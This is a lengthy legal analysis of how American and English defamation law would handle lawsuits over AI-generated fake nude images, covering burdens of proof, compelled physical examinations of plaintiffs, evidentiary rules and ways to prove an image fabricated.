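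The teacher would be better off suing in Iowa, if she could. The presumption of falsity that helped Crystal Kiesau survived there in *Bierman v. Weier*, but only for private plaintiffs who sue people outside the media over private matters. Scott Weier had written a memoir suggesting that his former wife's father had molested her as a child, and he distributed a few dozen copies. He could not get the case dismissed before trial, and his former wife and her father did not have to prove that the abuse never happened. The company he had paid to produce the book did get the claims against it dismissed, because the court classed it as a media defendant, to which the presumptions did not apply. Weier argued that the old rule is obsolete because people can now defend themselves cheaply online. Justice Mansfield was not persuaded that the internet restores reputations as well as it destroys them,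 Courthouse News reported.

The Iowa distinction is hard to apply to people who post online. Wiggins complained that the majority gave no test for who counts as media, and the Digital Media Law Project warned that bloggers could be denied the protection given to media defendants. A parent in a chat group almost certainly would be. Someone who runs a popular gossip page might argue that he counts as media, in which case the plaintiff would have to prove that the image is fake.

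Pennsylvania has never removed the rule that *Hepps* struck down. The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Burden of proof* (2023) requires the defendant to prove that a defamatory communication is true and that the subject of a defamatory comment is of public concern. The wording of the second requirement probably comes from an older defence for fair criticism. Courts cannot enforce the truth provision where the Constitution forbids it. In 1996 the state's highest court held that the Harrisburg *Patriot-News*, sued by a former prosecutor, could win before trial without showing that its story was true, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Newspaper not required to prove truth to win dismissal of libel claim* (1996). The provision still applies in private disputes. According to vLex's *Falsity*, a chapter of a practice handbook, Arizona reaches the same result through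 case law, requiring the defendant to prove truth when a private person sues over a private matter, unless the statement is privileged.

A qualified privilege protects some statements between people who share a legitimate interest, such as an employee's report of misconduct to a manager. The Kentucky Supreme Court explained in *Toler* that the plaintiff must then prove both falsity and malice, which in this setting includes ill will or knowledge that the accusation is false. Suppose a worried parent believes the nude is real and sends it only to the school's principal. The teacher would have to prove falsity and malice to win against him, but not against the parent who made the image. He could lose the privilege by sending the picture to far more people than necessary.

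A list of the elements of defamation can mislead about who must prove falsity. In Kentucky, the *Toler* opinion begins with the *Restatement*'s list, which includes a false statement, and then explains that courts presume falsity. A plaintiff's lawyer therefore also has to check the state's rule on the burden of proof.

### Whether the image is a matter of public concern

Courts decide whether speech is of public concern by its content, form and context. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, Justice Powell noted that the report served only the business interests of the agency and its customers, and that the five subscribers had agreed to keep it confidential. In a footnote, he gave an example close to the teacher's case. Without a separate rule for private matters, he wrote, a woman whom a jealous neighbour called a "whore" would have no effective remedy unless she could prove actual malice. He evidently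 considered a sexual insult between neighbours plainly a private matter.

The teacher should usually defeat the parent's best reply, which is that he was warning other parents about someone who teaches their children. Courts do treat school affairs as public business, and a parents' group is a natural place to discuss them. But an explicit picture has little bearing on whether a person teaches well, and a caption inviting people to enjoy it would undermine his claim that he meant to warn them. Her case would be harder if he had written a long post about staff conduct and attached the picture as evidence.

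A celebrity is a public figure, so she falls in the top row, and the cell depends on whether the video is a matter of public concern. Defendants can cite *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), where the Supreme Court defined public concern broadly enough to include any subject of legitimate news interest and added that offensiveness is irrelevant. A celebrity's sexual conduct often makes the news. But in *City of San Diego v. Roe* (2004), the Court held that sexually explicit videos a police officer sold of himself were not of public concern, even though he wore a police uniform in them, because they gave the public no information about how the department worked. A video made for sexual arousal and posted to a pornography site seems closer to *Roe*. Winning that point might not help a celebrity much, since the Supreme Court's general statements suggest that a public figure has to prove falsity anyway.

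The argument that a fabricated sexual image is a matter of public concern is strongest when it shows a political candidate. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964) the Court extended constitutional protection to anything that might touch on an official's fitness for office, and some voters would think that a real sex tape did. Whether the same file is a matter of public concern might also depend on where and how it is posted. Someone who posts it a week before the vote, with a caption asking whether the candidate should represent the district, is taking part in a political argument, however dishonestly, but an anonymous user who adds it to a collection of pornography is saying nothing about the election.

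The court has to assign the burden of proof before anybody has decided whether the picture is fake, so it has to ask whether the subject would concern the public if the picture might be real. It can't assume that the picture is fabricated and therefore tells the public nothing true. A picture of a candidate could be of public concern, but an actual nude photograph of the teacher would still be a private matter. The Illinois Supreme Court took that view of genuine intimate images in *People v. Austin* (2019), when it upheld a criminal law against sharing them without consent.

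A case may have to be tried again if the judge wrongly treats it as a private matter. Wade Brady sued a Texas newspaper, the *West Fort Bend Star*, over an article that portrayed him as drunk and unruly with a state trooper. *Texas Supreme Court Reverses and Remands an Important Media Defamation Case*, by the defendants' law firm, Jackson Walker, explains that the trial judge decided in 2011 that this was a private matter and told the jury that the defendants had to prove truth. Brady won damages. Justia's summary of *Brady v. Klentzman* records that the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had put the burden on the wrong side, and in January 2017 the Texas Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four. A plaintiff with a fabricated nude would have to show the picture to another jury at a second trial, so her lawyer might reasonably advise her to offer some proof of falsity even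 where the law does not require it.

### How the burden changes the teacher's choice

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the teacher can no longer find the staff photograph that the parent used. Without exposing herself, she can offer only her denial and an expert's cautious report on the file, which leave jurors 45 percent convinced that the nude is fake. If she also offers photographs of her body and answers questions about every intimate picture she has ever taken, they become 90 percent convinced. A party has to get past 50 percent to carry the burden of persuasion.

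If the teacher must prove falsity, she loses at 45 percent and wins at 90. She has to expose herself to have any chance.

Suppose the parent must prove truth and offers only the picture and his word. Jurors might be 30 percent convinced that the picture is real, 45 percent convinced that it is fake, and undecided for the remaining 25 percent. He has not passed 50 percent, so the person shown wins without exposing herself. If she had to prove falsity, the same evidence would leave her at 45 percent, and she would lose unless she offered more. The burden of proof alone therefore decides whether she has to give up her privacy.

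This result depends on the 25 percent of doubt that the jurors assign to neither side. If they assume the image must be either fake or real and divide all their belief between the two, being 45 percent sure that it is fake means being 55 percent sure that it is real. The parent would have met his burden, and she would lose under either rule unless she exposed herself to prove the image fake. Placing the burden on him protects her when his evidence is thin or the jury is evenly split. It does much less when jurors trust what they see, which is a danger with an image designed to look like a photograph.

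The burden of production gives her more protection. In a state that presumes falsity, the parent must bring forward some evidence of truth before she has to answer. If he has none, the judge can tell the jury to take the image as false, and their 45 percent does not matter. The picture alone is normally not enough, because a person who offers a picture as a record of real events has to produce something to show that it is one, such as testimony from whoever took it. The parent cannot honestly supply this. He may still respond by asking for her private photographs or a physical examination, so the presumption does not remove every risk of self-exposure.

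The standard of proof can matter too. *Hepps* left open how much evidence of falsity a private plaintiff needs, and courts have disagreed about whether public figures must prove falsity by clear and convincing evidence, the higher standard that applies to actual malice. If a celebrity's least intrusive evidence persuaded a jury that an image was 65 percent likely to be fake, she could win under the ordinary standard without exposing herself, but she would probably have to reveal more under the higher one.

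### Makers and reposters

Actual malice concerns what the defendant believed and has little to do with spite. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court explained that a publisher is reckless if it "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth. Failing to investigate is not enough, even when a sensible person would have done so.

The actual malice standard gives little protection to the person who made the image. A candidate who proves that the defendant typed the prompt or uploaded her photograph has usually proved actual malice too. If he labelled the picture as fake, his defence would depend on what the picture conveyed, as in Julian Byrd's case, rather than on what he believed.

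A reposter may truthfully say that he thought the image was real. Knowing that deepfakes exist does not show that he doubted this one, and his claim is more believable if the image is realistic. A celebrity suing him would look for evidence of specific doubts, such as that he cropped out a watermark, found the clip on a site that sells fakes, or joked in a private message that it was probably AI. The Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can also prove actual malice, so it would help her if he had refused to look at the original video when somebody offered it. Her denial alone usually will not be enough, because people also deny things that are true. It carries more weight if she sends evidence with it and he keeps the post up or shares it again, though courts are more cautious about liability for merely leaving an old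 post online.

The teacher has an easier task against a reposter, because she generally has to prove only negligence. Jurors may think that anyone who receives a nude of a local teacher should pause before forwarding it. In Iowa she may not have to prove even negligence, because the court in *Bierman* preserved a presumption of malice, among others. A neighbour who forwarded the picture in good faith could then be liable unless he proved that it was real, which he could not do because it is fake. This spares her from exposing herself, but makes him liable for a mistake that others also made.

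### England

English law presumes that a defamatory statement is false, whoever the claimant is. Under section 2 of the Defamation Act 2013, a defendant has a defence if he shows that the meaning conveyed by the statement is substantially true. The claimant has to prove that the defendant published the statement, that it refers to her, that it is defamatory and, under section 1, that it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. The defendant bears the burden of proving truth whether she is a teacher, an actress or a candidate for Parliament, and whether the image concerns a public or a private matter. Canada's common-law provinces also presume falsity.

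English law does not require an ordinary claimant to prove actual malice. A reposter's honest belief that the picture was real is not a defence by itself. If the maker pleads truth, court rules require him to verify his written defence with a statement that he believes its contents, and he can face proceedings for contempt of court if he knowingly verifies a falsehood.

The English rule does not guarantee that the teacher's sexual history stays out of the case. If a publication conveys several distinct meanings, the defence under section 2 can succeed even if the defendant proves only some of them, provided the rest would not seriously harm her reputation given what he has proved. A defendant who cannot show that she posed for this nude may therefore try to prove the broader accusation that she shares nudes.

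An English judgment may also be difficult to collect from an American. Under the federal SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts will enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment does, or if the defendant would also have been liable under American law. A private claimant suing the image's maker could probably meet the second condition, but an English politician who won against an American reposter without proving that the reposter had serious doubts about the image probably could not meet it.

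## When the defendant pleads that the accusation is true

Even where state law presumes the nude picture is false, the parent can win by proving that the teacher really posed for it. Lawyers call this a plea of truth or, in older cases, of justification. Because the parent made the picture with an app, he has no photographer or original file to bring as evidence, so he may ask the judge to help him get evidence from the teacher herself. He could request a medical examination or question her about her sexual past. He could also argue that the picture is close enough to the truth because she once posed for a different one.

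### Addie Bridwell's case

The request for a medical examination came up in the Indiana Supreme Court's *Kern v. Bridwell* (1889). Addie Bridwell was unmarried and under 21. Kern had called her a whore and said that she slept with a man named McCain, became pregnant and had an abortion. She sued him for slander, which is spoken defamation. Kern denied her claim in general terms and pleaded that what he had said was true. The jury awarded her $8,000, and the trial judge made her give up everything above $2,000.

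Kern had tried to prove through witnesses that Bridwell had been pregnant. A Mrs. Kern described Bridwell's condition and appearance at the time, as did John Boyd, who had seen her in December 1883. The trial judge would not let either of them say whether they thought she was pregnant. Kern lost that point on appeal because his lawyers had not followed the procedure for preserving it. The judge had also refused Kern's request to order Bridwell to let medical experts examine her.

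Justice Olds upheld the refusal. Kern's lawyers had cited no case approving such an examination, and Olds thought none existed. His main reason was fairness. A person who chooses to make such a charge, and then defends himself by saying it is true, has to prove it "without invading the privacy of the person about whom the charge is made." Kern wanted the court to help him search for something useful, and to lend its power as "a means of humiliating her still more." Olds thought the trial judge had been exceedingly lenient in cutting the award, and he added 5 percent to what Kern owed.

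The ruling protected Bridwell only from a compulsory inspection, although two witnesses had described her body to the jury. Olds did not say that an examination would have been useless, and he would apparently have refused one even if it could have settled whether she had been pregnant. This makes *Kern* a stronger precedent for the teacher than a ruling that the evidence was worthless would be.

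Some of the opinion reflects nineteenth-century attitudes. Olds stressed that Bridwell was a "young unmarried female", and courts then had particular reasons for protecting such women. Pruitt (2003) argues that judges in sexual slander cases of that century treated a woman's reputation for chastity as a kind of property, largely for the benefit of her father or husband, and ignored the injury to her dignity. But Olds's point about the accuser's choice does not depend on the plaintiff's age, sex or virginity, so it would protect a man, a divorced woman or a former pornographic performer equally well.

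### Pearl Jones's case

Five years later, in *McArthur v. State* (1894), the Arkansas Supreme Court also refused an examination, but in a criminal case and for different reasons. Arkansas made it a crime to accuse someone falsely of fornication or adultery. McArthur admitted saying that Pearl Jones had slept with his sons and claimed it was true. A jury convicted him, and he received a three-year prison sentence. The trial judge had refused to order a physical examination of Jones, and McArthur's lawyers complained that the judge had also stopped them from arguing that her failure to undergo one counted against her.

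Justice Riddick agreed with the trial judge about the examination. He wrote that a chaste woman "would naturally shrink" from one, and so would a guilty woman who feared detection, so Jones's refusal gave the jury no reason to think the accusation true. Even if a doctor could tell whether she had ever had sex, the result could not show whether she had done so with McArthur's sons. The state's lawyers had gone further, citing *Gray's Anatomy* to argue that an examination would show nothing, but the court did not rely on that argument.

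McArthur still won a new trial, because the judge had told the jury that he had to prove his accusation true and that the law presumed Jones to be chaste. The statute punished only false accusations, so the prosecution had to prove the accusation false beyond a reasonable doubt. Riddick quoted a Wisconsin decision for the point that such presumptions serve "as a weapon of defense, not of assault." A presumption of good character can help a woman who sues for money, but the state cannot use it to send her accuser to prison. A prosecutor today would face the same difficulty in charging the maker of a fabricated nude under a law that required proof that the image conveyed something false.

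The ruling on the examination is especially useful to a modern plaintiff because it did not depend on the burden of proof. Although the prosecution had to prove falsity, the Arkansas Supreme Court refused to make Jones undergo an examination or let the jury hold her refusal against her.

A mistake by the prosecutor exposed part of Jones's private life. He asked her in court whether she had ever had sex with any man, although the accusation concerned only McArthur's sons. She said she had not, which allowed McArthur to offer evidence that she had slept with a man named Joe Darr. Riddick explained that this evidence could only contradict her testimony and could never justify the accusation. If the prosecutor had asked only about the sons, the jury should not have heard about Darr. The teacher's lawyer would likewise do better to ask whether she posed for this picture than whether she has ever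 posed nude.

### How courts gained the power to order examinations

Federal courts had rejected compulsory examinations in 1891, in a personal injury case. Clara Botsford sued a railway after an upper berth in a sleeping car fell on her head. Three days before trial, the company asked for a surgical examination and offered to let her own surgeon and lawyers attend. The trial judge said he had no power to order one, and she won $10,000.

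Justice Gray agreed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Union Pacific Railway Company v. Botsford* that no such power existed. He wrote that making anyone "lay bare the body" without lawful authority was "an indignity, an assault and a trespass." English courts had allowed inspections in a few old situations, such as when a condemned woman said she was pregnant or a spouse sought to end a marriage on the ground of impotence, but he found no support for them in an ordinary lawsuit. State courts had disagreed with one another. Gray called Indiana's decisions, including *Kern*, "conflicting and indecisive", and listed Arkansas among the states whose courts ordered examinations in injury suits. McArthur's lawyers relied on that Arkansas practice three years later and failed, so at least one state would examine an injured plaintiff but not a woman suffering from a sexual accusation.

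Under Gray's opinion, if a plaintiff unreasonably refused to show her injuries, the jury could consider that when judging her good faith. In *McArthur*, by contrast, the refusal was given no weight. The cases also differ on their facts, because Botsford's injuries were the basis of her claim, while Jones's body was not the subject of the accusation against her.

Justice Brewer dissented, arguing that "truth and justice are more sacred than any personal consideration." He found it strange that a plaintiff could roll up his sleeve to show the jury a wound, yet refuse to do so when the other side suspected there was no wound. He proposed that the judge halt or dismiss the case if a plaintiff refused, rather than jail the plaintiff.

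The law later came close to Brewer's position. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 35, in force since 1938, lets a judge order a party to undergo an examination by a licensed examiner if the party's physical or mental condition is "in controversy" and the other side shows good cause. The order must specify the manner and scope of the examination. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Sibbach v. Wilson* (1941), but set aside a contempt order against a woman who had refused to comply. Under the rules, a judge cannot punish this kind of refusal as contempt, but can treat the disputed fact as proved against the party who refused, exclude that party's evidence or dismiss their case. Indiana and most other states have adopted similar rules.

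The teacher would therefore have less protection than Bridwell, but the defendant would still have to justify an examination. In *Schlagenhauf v. Holder* (1964), other parties to a lawsuit over a bus crash wanted several kinds of specialist to examine the driver. The Supreme Court held that relevance and bare allegations were not enough. The person requesting an examination has to show that each condition is "really and genuinely in controversy" and that there is good cause for each particular examination. A judge can also consider whether the person requesting it could get the information some other way. The Court added that an injured plaintiff can put her own condition in controversy through what she claims.

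The teacher's own claims may therefore matter as much as what the parent says about her. If her complaint alleges only that she never posed for the picture, he would struggle to show that her anatomy is genuinely in dispute, particularly when the staff photograph could be used to settle the question. His request is much easier to justify if she alleges that the body is not hers and offers a doctor's report to prove it. A judge may then accept Brewer's argument that she cannot show the jury only the evidence she chooses.

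A claim for severe psychological harm creates a similar risk because it can put her mental condition in controversy, but judges often refuse psychiatric examinations when a plaintiff claims only the distress that anyone would feel. Suing over something sexual does not automatically give the other side her medical records. *Judges Denies SpaceX Access to Plaintiff's Medical Records* (2026), a report by the news site MyNewsLA, describes a Los Angeles judge again denying SpaceX the records of Michelle Dopak, an employee who alleged that she became pregnant after a supervisor coerced her into a sexual relationship. Her case concerns harassment and discrimination, and a judge might see the records differently in a defamation case where the defendant pleaded truth.

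No leading American decision seems to settle whether a defendant can have a plaintiff's body examined to compare it with a disputed picture. Criminal trials give some idea of how such a comparison might go. At his 2008 trial in Chicago, the singer R. Kelly chose to make his own body an issue, arguing that he could not be the man in a sex tape because he had a mole on his back and that man did not. The prosecution pointed to a dark spot in some frames, the defence replied that it was a flaw in the recording, and the comparison did not settle the argument.

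### Questions about her sexual past

A defendant who cannot have the plaintiff examined can still question her, but in cases of alleged sexual misconduct, Rule 412 of the federal *Rules of Evidence* limits what he may ask. It generally bars evidence of a victim's other sexual behaviour or "sexual predisposition". The committee that revised the rule in 1994 took "sexual predisposition" to include how she dresses, talks or lives. In a civil case, a judge can admit such evidence only if its value substantially outweighs the harm to the victim and the danger of unfair prejudice. A party who wants to use it must normally file a motion at least 14 days before trial, and the judge hears the argument in private.

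According to the committee's note, the rule does not protect someone who cannot reasonably be called a victim of sexual misconduct. The note gives the example of a plaintiff who sues for defamation over statements about sexual misconduct, where the defendant offers the evidence to show that the statements were true or did not damage her reputation. Rule 404, which generally bars a party from using someone's character to prove how they acted, does not help her either. She has to rely on Rule 401, which requires that evidence make some fact that matters to the case more or less likely, and Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value.

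Rules 412 and 403 have opposite defaults. Suppose the harm from admitting an old private photograph of the teacher would about equal its modest value as evidence. A judge would exclude it under Rule 412 because its value does not substantially outweigh the harm, but admit it under Rule 403 because the harm does not substantially outweigh its value. Rule 412 also counts harm to the victim separately, while Rule 403 mentions only prejudice to the fairness of the trial.

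The exception for defamation makes sense for an ordinary accusation. If a newspaper calls someone promiscuous and she sues, the jury has to decide about her sexual behaviour, and a rule excluding evidence of it would prevent the newspaper from proving the truth. The reasoning is weaker for a synthetic intimate image, where the question is whether one event took place. The teacher's relationships are almost no evidence of whether she posed for one picture. Her lawyer can make that argument under Rule 401 without any special protection. *McArthur* supports the argument, since the court there treated evidence about other men as no answer to a charge about McArthur's sons.

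The teacher could also argue that Rule 412 does apply, because making and circulating a sexual image of someone without her consent is sexual misconduct, and she is its victim. The committee wrote its example with statements *about* misconduct in mind, years before making a statement could itself be the misconduct. It also said that the rule can apply even if the plaintiff's complaint does not allege misconduct. The parent would answer that the note expressly names defamation actions and that he is offering the evidence for the purposes it describes. Both readings are reasonable, though the parent's fits the words of the note more closely.

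Her position would be stronger if a pupil or colleague had made the picture and she sued for harassment, because the committee expressly applied the rule to workplace harassment suits. A judge who heard both claims together would have to decide whether evidence that Rule 412 excluded from the harassment claim could be admitted on the defamation claim. State courts have their own versions of these rules, and some protect victims only in criminal cases.

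The argument that the teacher's reputation was already poor is separate from the plea of truth, because it depends on what other people thought of her. If she once sent a nude photograph to a partner who never showed it to anyone, the pupils' parents could not have thought less of her for it, so it is no evidence that her reputation was already poor. The parent may still want to use the photograph to support his plea of truth, because a true fact can be a defence even if nobody knew it.

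### When real nude pictures exist

A defendant does not have to prove that every detail he conveyed was accurate. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson complained that a journalist had quoted him as saying things he never said. The Supreme Court ruled that changing someone's words on purpose does not make a quotation false unless the change materially alters its meaning. More generally, a statement is substantially true if the truth would have had the same effect on the reader's mind.

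In the teacher's case, this test compares what viewers thought of her after seeing the fake nude with what they would have thought if they had known the truth. If she has never posed nude for anyone, the difference is obvious. If she once sent a nude photograph to a boyfriend, the parent will argue that viewers who knew this would have thought no better of her. But sending a private picture to a partner is different from posing for one that reaches other parents at her school, and a comparable difference was enough for James Tharpe's case to continue.

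The result depends largely on whether the accusation is general or specific. In *Guccione v. Hustler Magazine* (1986), a federal appeals court reversed a judgment for Bob Guccione, the publisher of *Penthouse*. *Hustler* had written that he was married and had a live-in girlfriend. He had divorced by then, but had lived with her for 13 years while married. The court found the accusation substantially true because readers would have reacted much the same way to the real facts. That reasoning suits an accusation about how someone lives. In *McArthur*, which involved a specific accusation, the Arkansas court followed a Texas decision that a defendant may prove only the acts his words covered. A picture amounts to an accusation that someone posed on one occasion, so it resembles the charge against Pearl Jones more than the remark about Guccione. A caption such as "she sends these to everyone"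 would make the accusation general and open much more of the teacher's past to questioning.

A defendant can also concede that the picture is false but argue that it did her no further harm. Courts have recognised two forms of this argument. Under the incremental harm doctrine, a false statement does not support a claim if it adds nothing significant to the damage done by true statements in the same publication. Under the libel-proof plaintiff doctrine, someone's reputation on a subject may already be so bad that another falsehood cannot lower it. The court in *Guccione* also relied on this doctrine. In *Masson*, the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment does not require the incremental harm doctrine, so each state can decide whether to accept it.

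Antonin Scalia, then an appeals court judge, attacked both ideas in *Liberty Lobby v. Anderson* (1984). He doubted that a person has a single reputation that bad facts can use up. Benedict Arnold betrayed his country, Scalia wrote, but "he was not a shoplifter to boot", and nobody should be free to say that he was while knowing it to be false. His argument is especially persuasive when a woman's real intimate pictures have leaked and someone else then adds fabricated ones, because viewers who know that she took a private picture for a partner do not already believe that she performs in pornography.

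Courts have accepted that a nude picture can do new harm to someone who has already been pictured nude. The actress Robyn Douglass had posed nude for *Playboy*, and *Hustler* later printed other nude photographs of her by the same photographer. In *Douglass v. Hustler Magazine* (1985), Judge Richard Posner decided that a jury could find that *Hustler* had falsely portrayed her as willing to appear in its pages, a more degrading association than *Playboy*, although the court ordered a new trial for other reasons. But even a plaintiff who wins this argument has to discuss her real pictures in court. The incremental harm doctrine adds to that exposure, because the judge has to compare the real pictures with the invented one.

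### Whether the accuser chose to make the charge

Olds began from the idea that Kern had made his accusation voluntarily and should have had proof of it. That reasoning applies even more strongly to someone who fabricates an image, because Kern may have believed the rumours he spread, but the parent knows there was no photograph until he made one. Modern federal pleading rules, which many states follow, require a lawyer to certify that factual claims have evidentiary support or are likely to have it after further investigation. A maker who admits to his lawyer that he used an app cannot properly plead that the teacher posed. He is more likely to deny that he posted the picture, say that nobody believed it, or rely on some other picture to argue that the accusation is substantially true.

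The same pleading rules also weaken *Kern* by letting a defendant who does suspect that a picture is real plead truth first and look for evidence afterwards, including in the plaintiff's own files. Olds objected to this use of the courts. Kern's main obstacle was that his only evidence was his witnesses' impressions, while a modern defendant can point to a convincing picture as his reason for believing that more evidence exists. A judge who knows how easily anyone can make such a picture should give that reason little weight.

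The argument that an accuser should have his evidence ready is weaker for reposters. A person who forwards the nude with the words "look what Miss Smith does at weekends" has still chosen to accuse her. Someone who asks a friend whether the picture is real has hardly made a charge, and it seems harsher to expect him to have evidence. In the United States an online reposter may not need to plead truth, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law of 1996, protects users as well as platforms from liability for information that somebody else provided. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article. The protection does not cover defamatory words that the reposter adds himself, so he would still have to prove an accusation made in his own caption.

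### Whether the accuser carries the burden

Kern had to prove that his accusation was true, and so would the parent in states that presume falsity. Where *Hepps* applies, the plaintiff has to prove falsity, so the defendant need not plead truth. He can argue that she has not proved her case without claiming under oath that the picture is real. Olds criticised a man who "defends by alleging the truth of his assertion", and that criticism does not apply to a defendant who makes no such claim.

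*McArthur* is the better precedent for a plaintiff in this position, because the court refused to order the examination even though the prosecution had to prove falsity. But neither decision relieves the pressure of that burden, since both concern only what a court may force a woman to do. A plaintiff with too little other evidence may still decide to expose herself without an order.

Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, has said through her lawyer that she is prepared to do this. The American podcaster Candace Owens has repeatedly claimed that Macron was born male, though their dispute does not involve an AI-generated image. *Macron v. Owens* (2025), the complaint the Macrons filed in Delaware, quotes Owens offering to stake her "entire professional reputation" on the claim. Before suing, the Macrons sent Owens childhood photographs and a newspaper announcement of Brigitte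 Macron's birth, according to AAP's *Word mixup leads to false claim the Macrons dropped lawsuit*, but Owens kept repeating the claim.

The Journal's *Why is France's First Lady Brigitte Macron taking steps* reported that the Macrons' lawyer, Tom Clare, said in September 2025 that they would present expert testimony that was "scientific in nature". STV News' *Macrons to provide evidence proving Brigitte is a woman, lawyer says* quotes him saying that it was "incredibly upsetting" to have to offer this kind of proof, but that Brigitte Macron was ready to "subject herself in a very public way". As a public figure, she has to prove falsity and actual malice. Under the rule in *Kern*, Owens would have had to produce her own proof before Macron had to offer any.

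Offering this evidence may also lead to a demand for more. Owens has said she will ask for an examination by an independent doctor and for Macron's medical records, according to 112.ua's *Brigitte Macron may undergo a medical examination*, which relies on the British tabloid *The Sun*. Macron's own scientific evidence would help Owens argue under Rule 35 that Macron's body is genuinely in controversy.

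The rulings so far concern where the Macrons can sue. Owens's lawyers argued that the case did not belong in Delaware, and in October 2026 a judge there ruled that he had no jurisdiction over her personally but let the claims against her companies continue. AsiaOne's *France's Macron and wife file new lawsuit against US podcaster Owens* (2026) reports that the couple then sued her in federal court in Tennessee, where she lives, and EconoTimes' *Macrons File New Defamation Suit Against Candace Owens in Tennessee* (2026) dates the filing to November 4. Rule 35 applies directly in the Tennessee court.

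Birth records or a laboratory test can establish whether Macron was born female, because that is a lasting fact, but no test of the teacher's body could show that she never posed on some unknown date. Even complete exposure would therefore give the teacher less certainty than it could give Macron.

### Whether a court should search her body for his evidence

The last premise has two parts in the opinions. Olds thought it unfair to humiliate a woman to help the man who had accused her. Riddick thought an examination would not answer the question anyway. Olds's fairness objection applies unchanged to a fabricated nude. Riddick's objection is less secure, because a nude shows a particular body, and comparing it with the plaintiff's may be informative.

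Comparing the teacher's body with the nude is much better at exposing a fake than at confirming a genuine picture. Suppose she has a surgical scar on her abdomen that the nude lacks. With invented numbers, perhaps 5 percent of genuine photographs would fail to show the scar, because of lighting, retouching or their age, while 99 percent of software-made bodies would lack it. The missing scar is then about 20 times as likely if the picture is fake. Suppose instead that her general build matches the nude. This might be true of 95 percent of genuine photographs and 60 percent of fakes, since the software estimates her build from the clothed picture. The match is only about 1.6 times as likely if the picture is real, which would barely help a parent who has to prove the accusation true.

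A defendant who knows that he made the image therefore has little to gain from an accurate examination. If he asks for one, he probably hopes that the plaintiff will drop the case rather than undergo it. A reposter who believes the picture is real might want the answer, and his request deserves more thought. Rule 35 lets a judge treat the two differently by asking what evidence of authenticity the defendant has apart from the picture. Olds's principle fits easily within the good cause requirement, and judges could refuse an examination to anyone who offers only the image.

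Hidden distinctive marks are the hardest case for the plaintiff. If the nude shows a tattoo that she always keeps covered, the match would be strong evidence that the picture is genuine. But the match would also be consistent with a fake made by a former partner who remembered the tattoo or gave the software a real intimate photograph to copy. Examining her would confirm only that the tattoo exists, which she could simply admit. The remaining question would be how the maker knew about it, and the answer would be on his devices.

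## Proving fabrication without exposing the plaintiff

The staff photograph is one of seven kinds of evidence that could help the teacher show that the nude is fake without exposing her body. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest. Its last column covers the hardest case, in which nobody knows who posted the picture and software generated all of it.

| Evidence | What it can show | When she can get it | Anonymous poster, image generated from scratch |
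|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the app or account | The upload, the instruction and the finished picture | After she has identified the user and sued | Only if the tool's operator can be found and kept them |
| The defendant's admission | That he made the picture | After she has sued him, or earlier if he boasted about it | No |
| The clothed source photograph | That the nude copies its face, pose and background | At once, if she recognises it | No, though she may find pictures that the software learned her face from |
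| The original performer's footage | Whose body it is | Once somebody finds it | No |
| Provenance data or a watermark | That an AI tool made or edited the file | At once, if nobody has stripped it out | Sometimes |
| Her sworn denial | That she never posed | Always | Yes |
| A forensic expert or detector | That the file has traces typical of software | Always, if she can pay | Yes, but weakly |

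### The photograph, the admission and the records

The source photograph ranks third but will often be the most useful, because the teacher can attach it to her complaint. The lawsuit over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how quickly a plaintiff can have that photograph. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), a South Carolina woman alleges that she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on January 2, 2026, and found the next day that Grok had used it to generate and post an image of her. An Ohio plaintiff posted a photograph on January 1 and says at least six altered versions appeared over the next two days.

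The dates help as much as the match. If the clothed picture was public first, or the school photographer still has the camera file, a defendant can't easily claim that the nude is the original and that the plaintiff had software add the clothes.

Grok's design could also leave a public record of the whole process. A user could tag the chatbot in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and it would reply publicly with the result, so one thread might contain the original image, the instruction and the altered image. The plaintiffs in that case reported the images to X to have them taken down, as most people would do first. A victim who plans to sue should save the thread before reporting it, because a successful report removes her best evidence along with the picture. If the person shown is under 18, her family should go to the police instead of saving copies, since possessing such an image can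 itself be a crime.

The teacher's lawyer can seek an admission by sending the parent a written request to admit that he ran the staff photograph through a nudify app. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 36, which many states copy, a party who does not answer within 30 days has admitted the point, and the judge treats it as settled for that lawsuit. If he denies it and she later proves it, he normally has to pay her costs of proving it. Her lawyer can also use his messages to friends as evidence, because the hearsay rule, which keeps out many statements made outside court, does not exclude a party's own statements when the other side offers them.

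The records would prove the most because they capture the fabrication itself, but they are harder to get. Federal law generally bars an online service from giving a private litigant the contents of a customer's communications, and a judge might treat the parent's prompts and uploads as contents. But the parent can retrieve his own history, so she can demand it from him in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. If he deletes it on purpose after he expects a lawsuit, Rule 37 lets the judge tell jurors to presume that it would have hurt his case.

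An AI company may sue the user itself. Moon (2026) reported in Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that xAI had sued a man for using Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children. A company that sues has presumably linked the images to a user, and a victim could ask for the records that show the link.

### Watermarks and her own word

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records where it came from. The main standard is C2PA, whose labels, called Content Credentials, can show which tool made or edited a picture. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to the picture itself. If the nude carries either one, the teacher has easily obtained evidence that it is fake. The absence of both is almost no evidence that it is real, because a screenshot usually discards attached data and the makers of a nudify app have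 no reason to add a watermark.

Even a clear mark showing that software edited an image does not establish that the plaintiff never posed nude, because sharpening a genuine nude with an AI tool may leave the same mark as fabricating one. The mark is much stronger evidence when presented with the original photo of her clothed.

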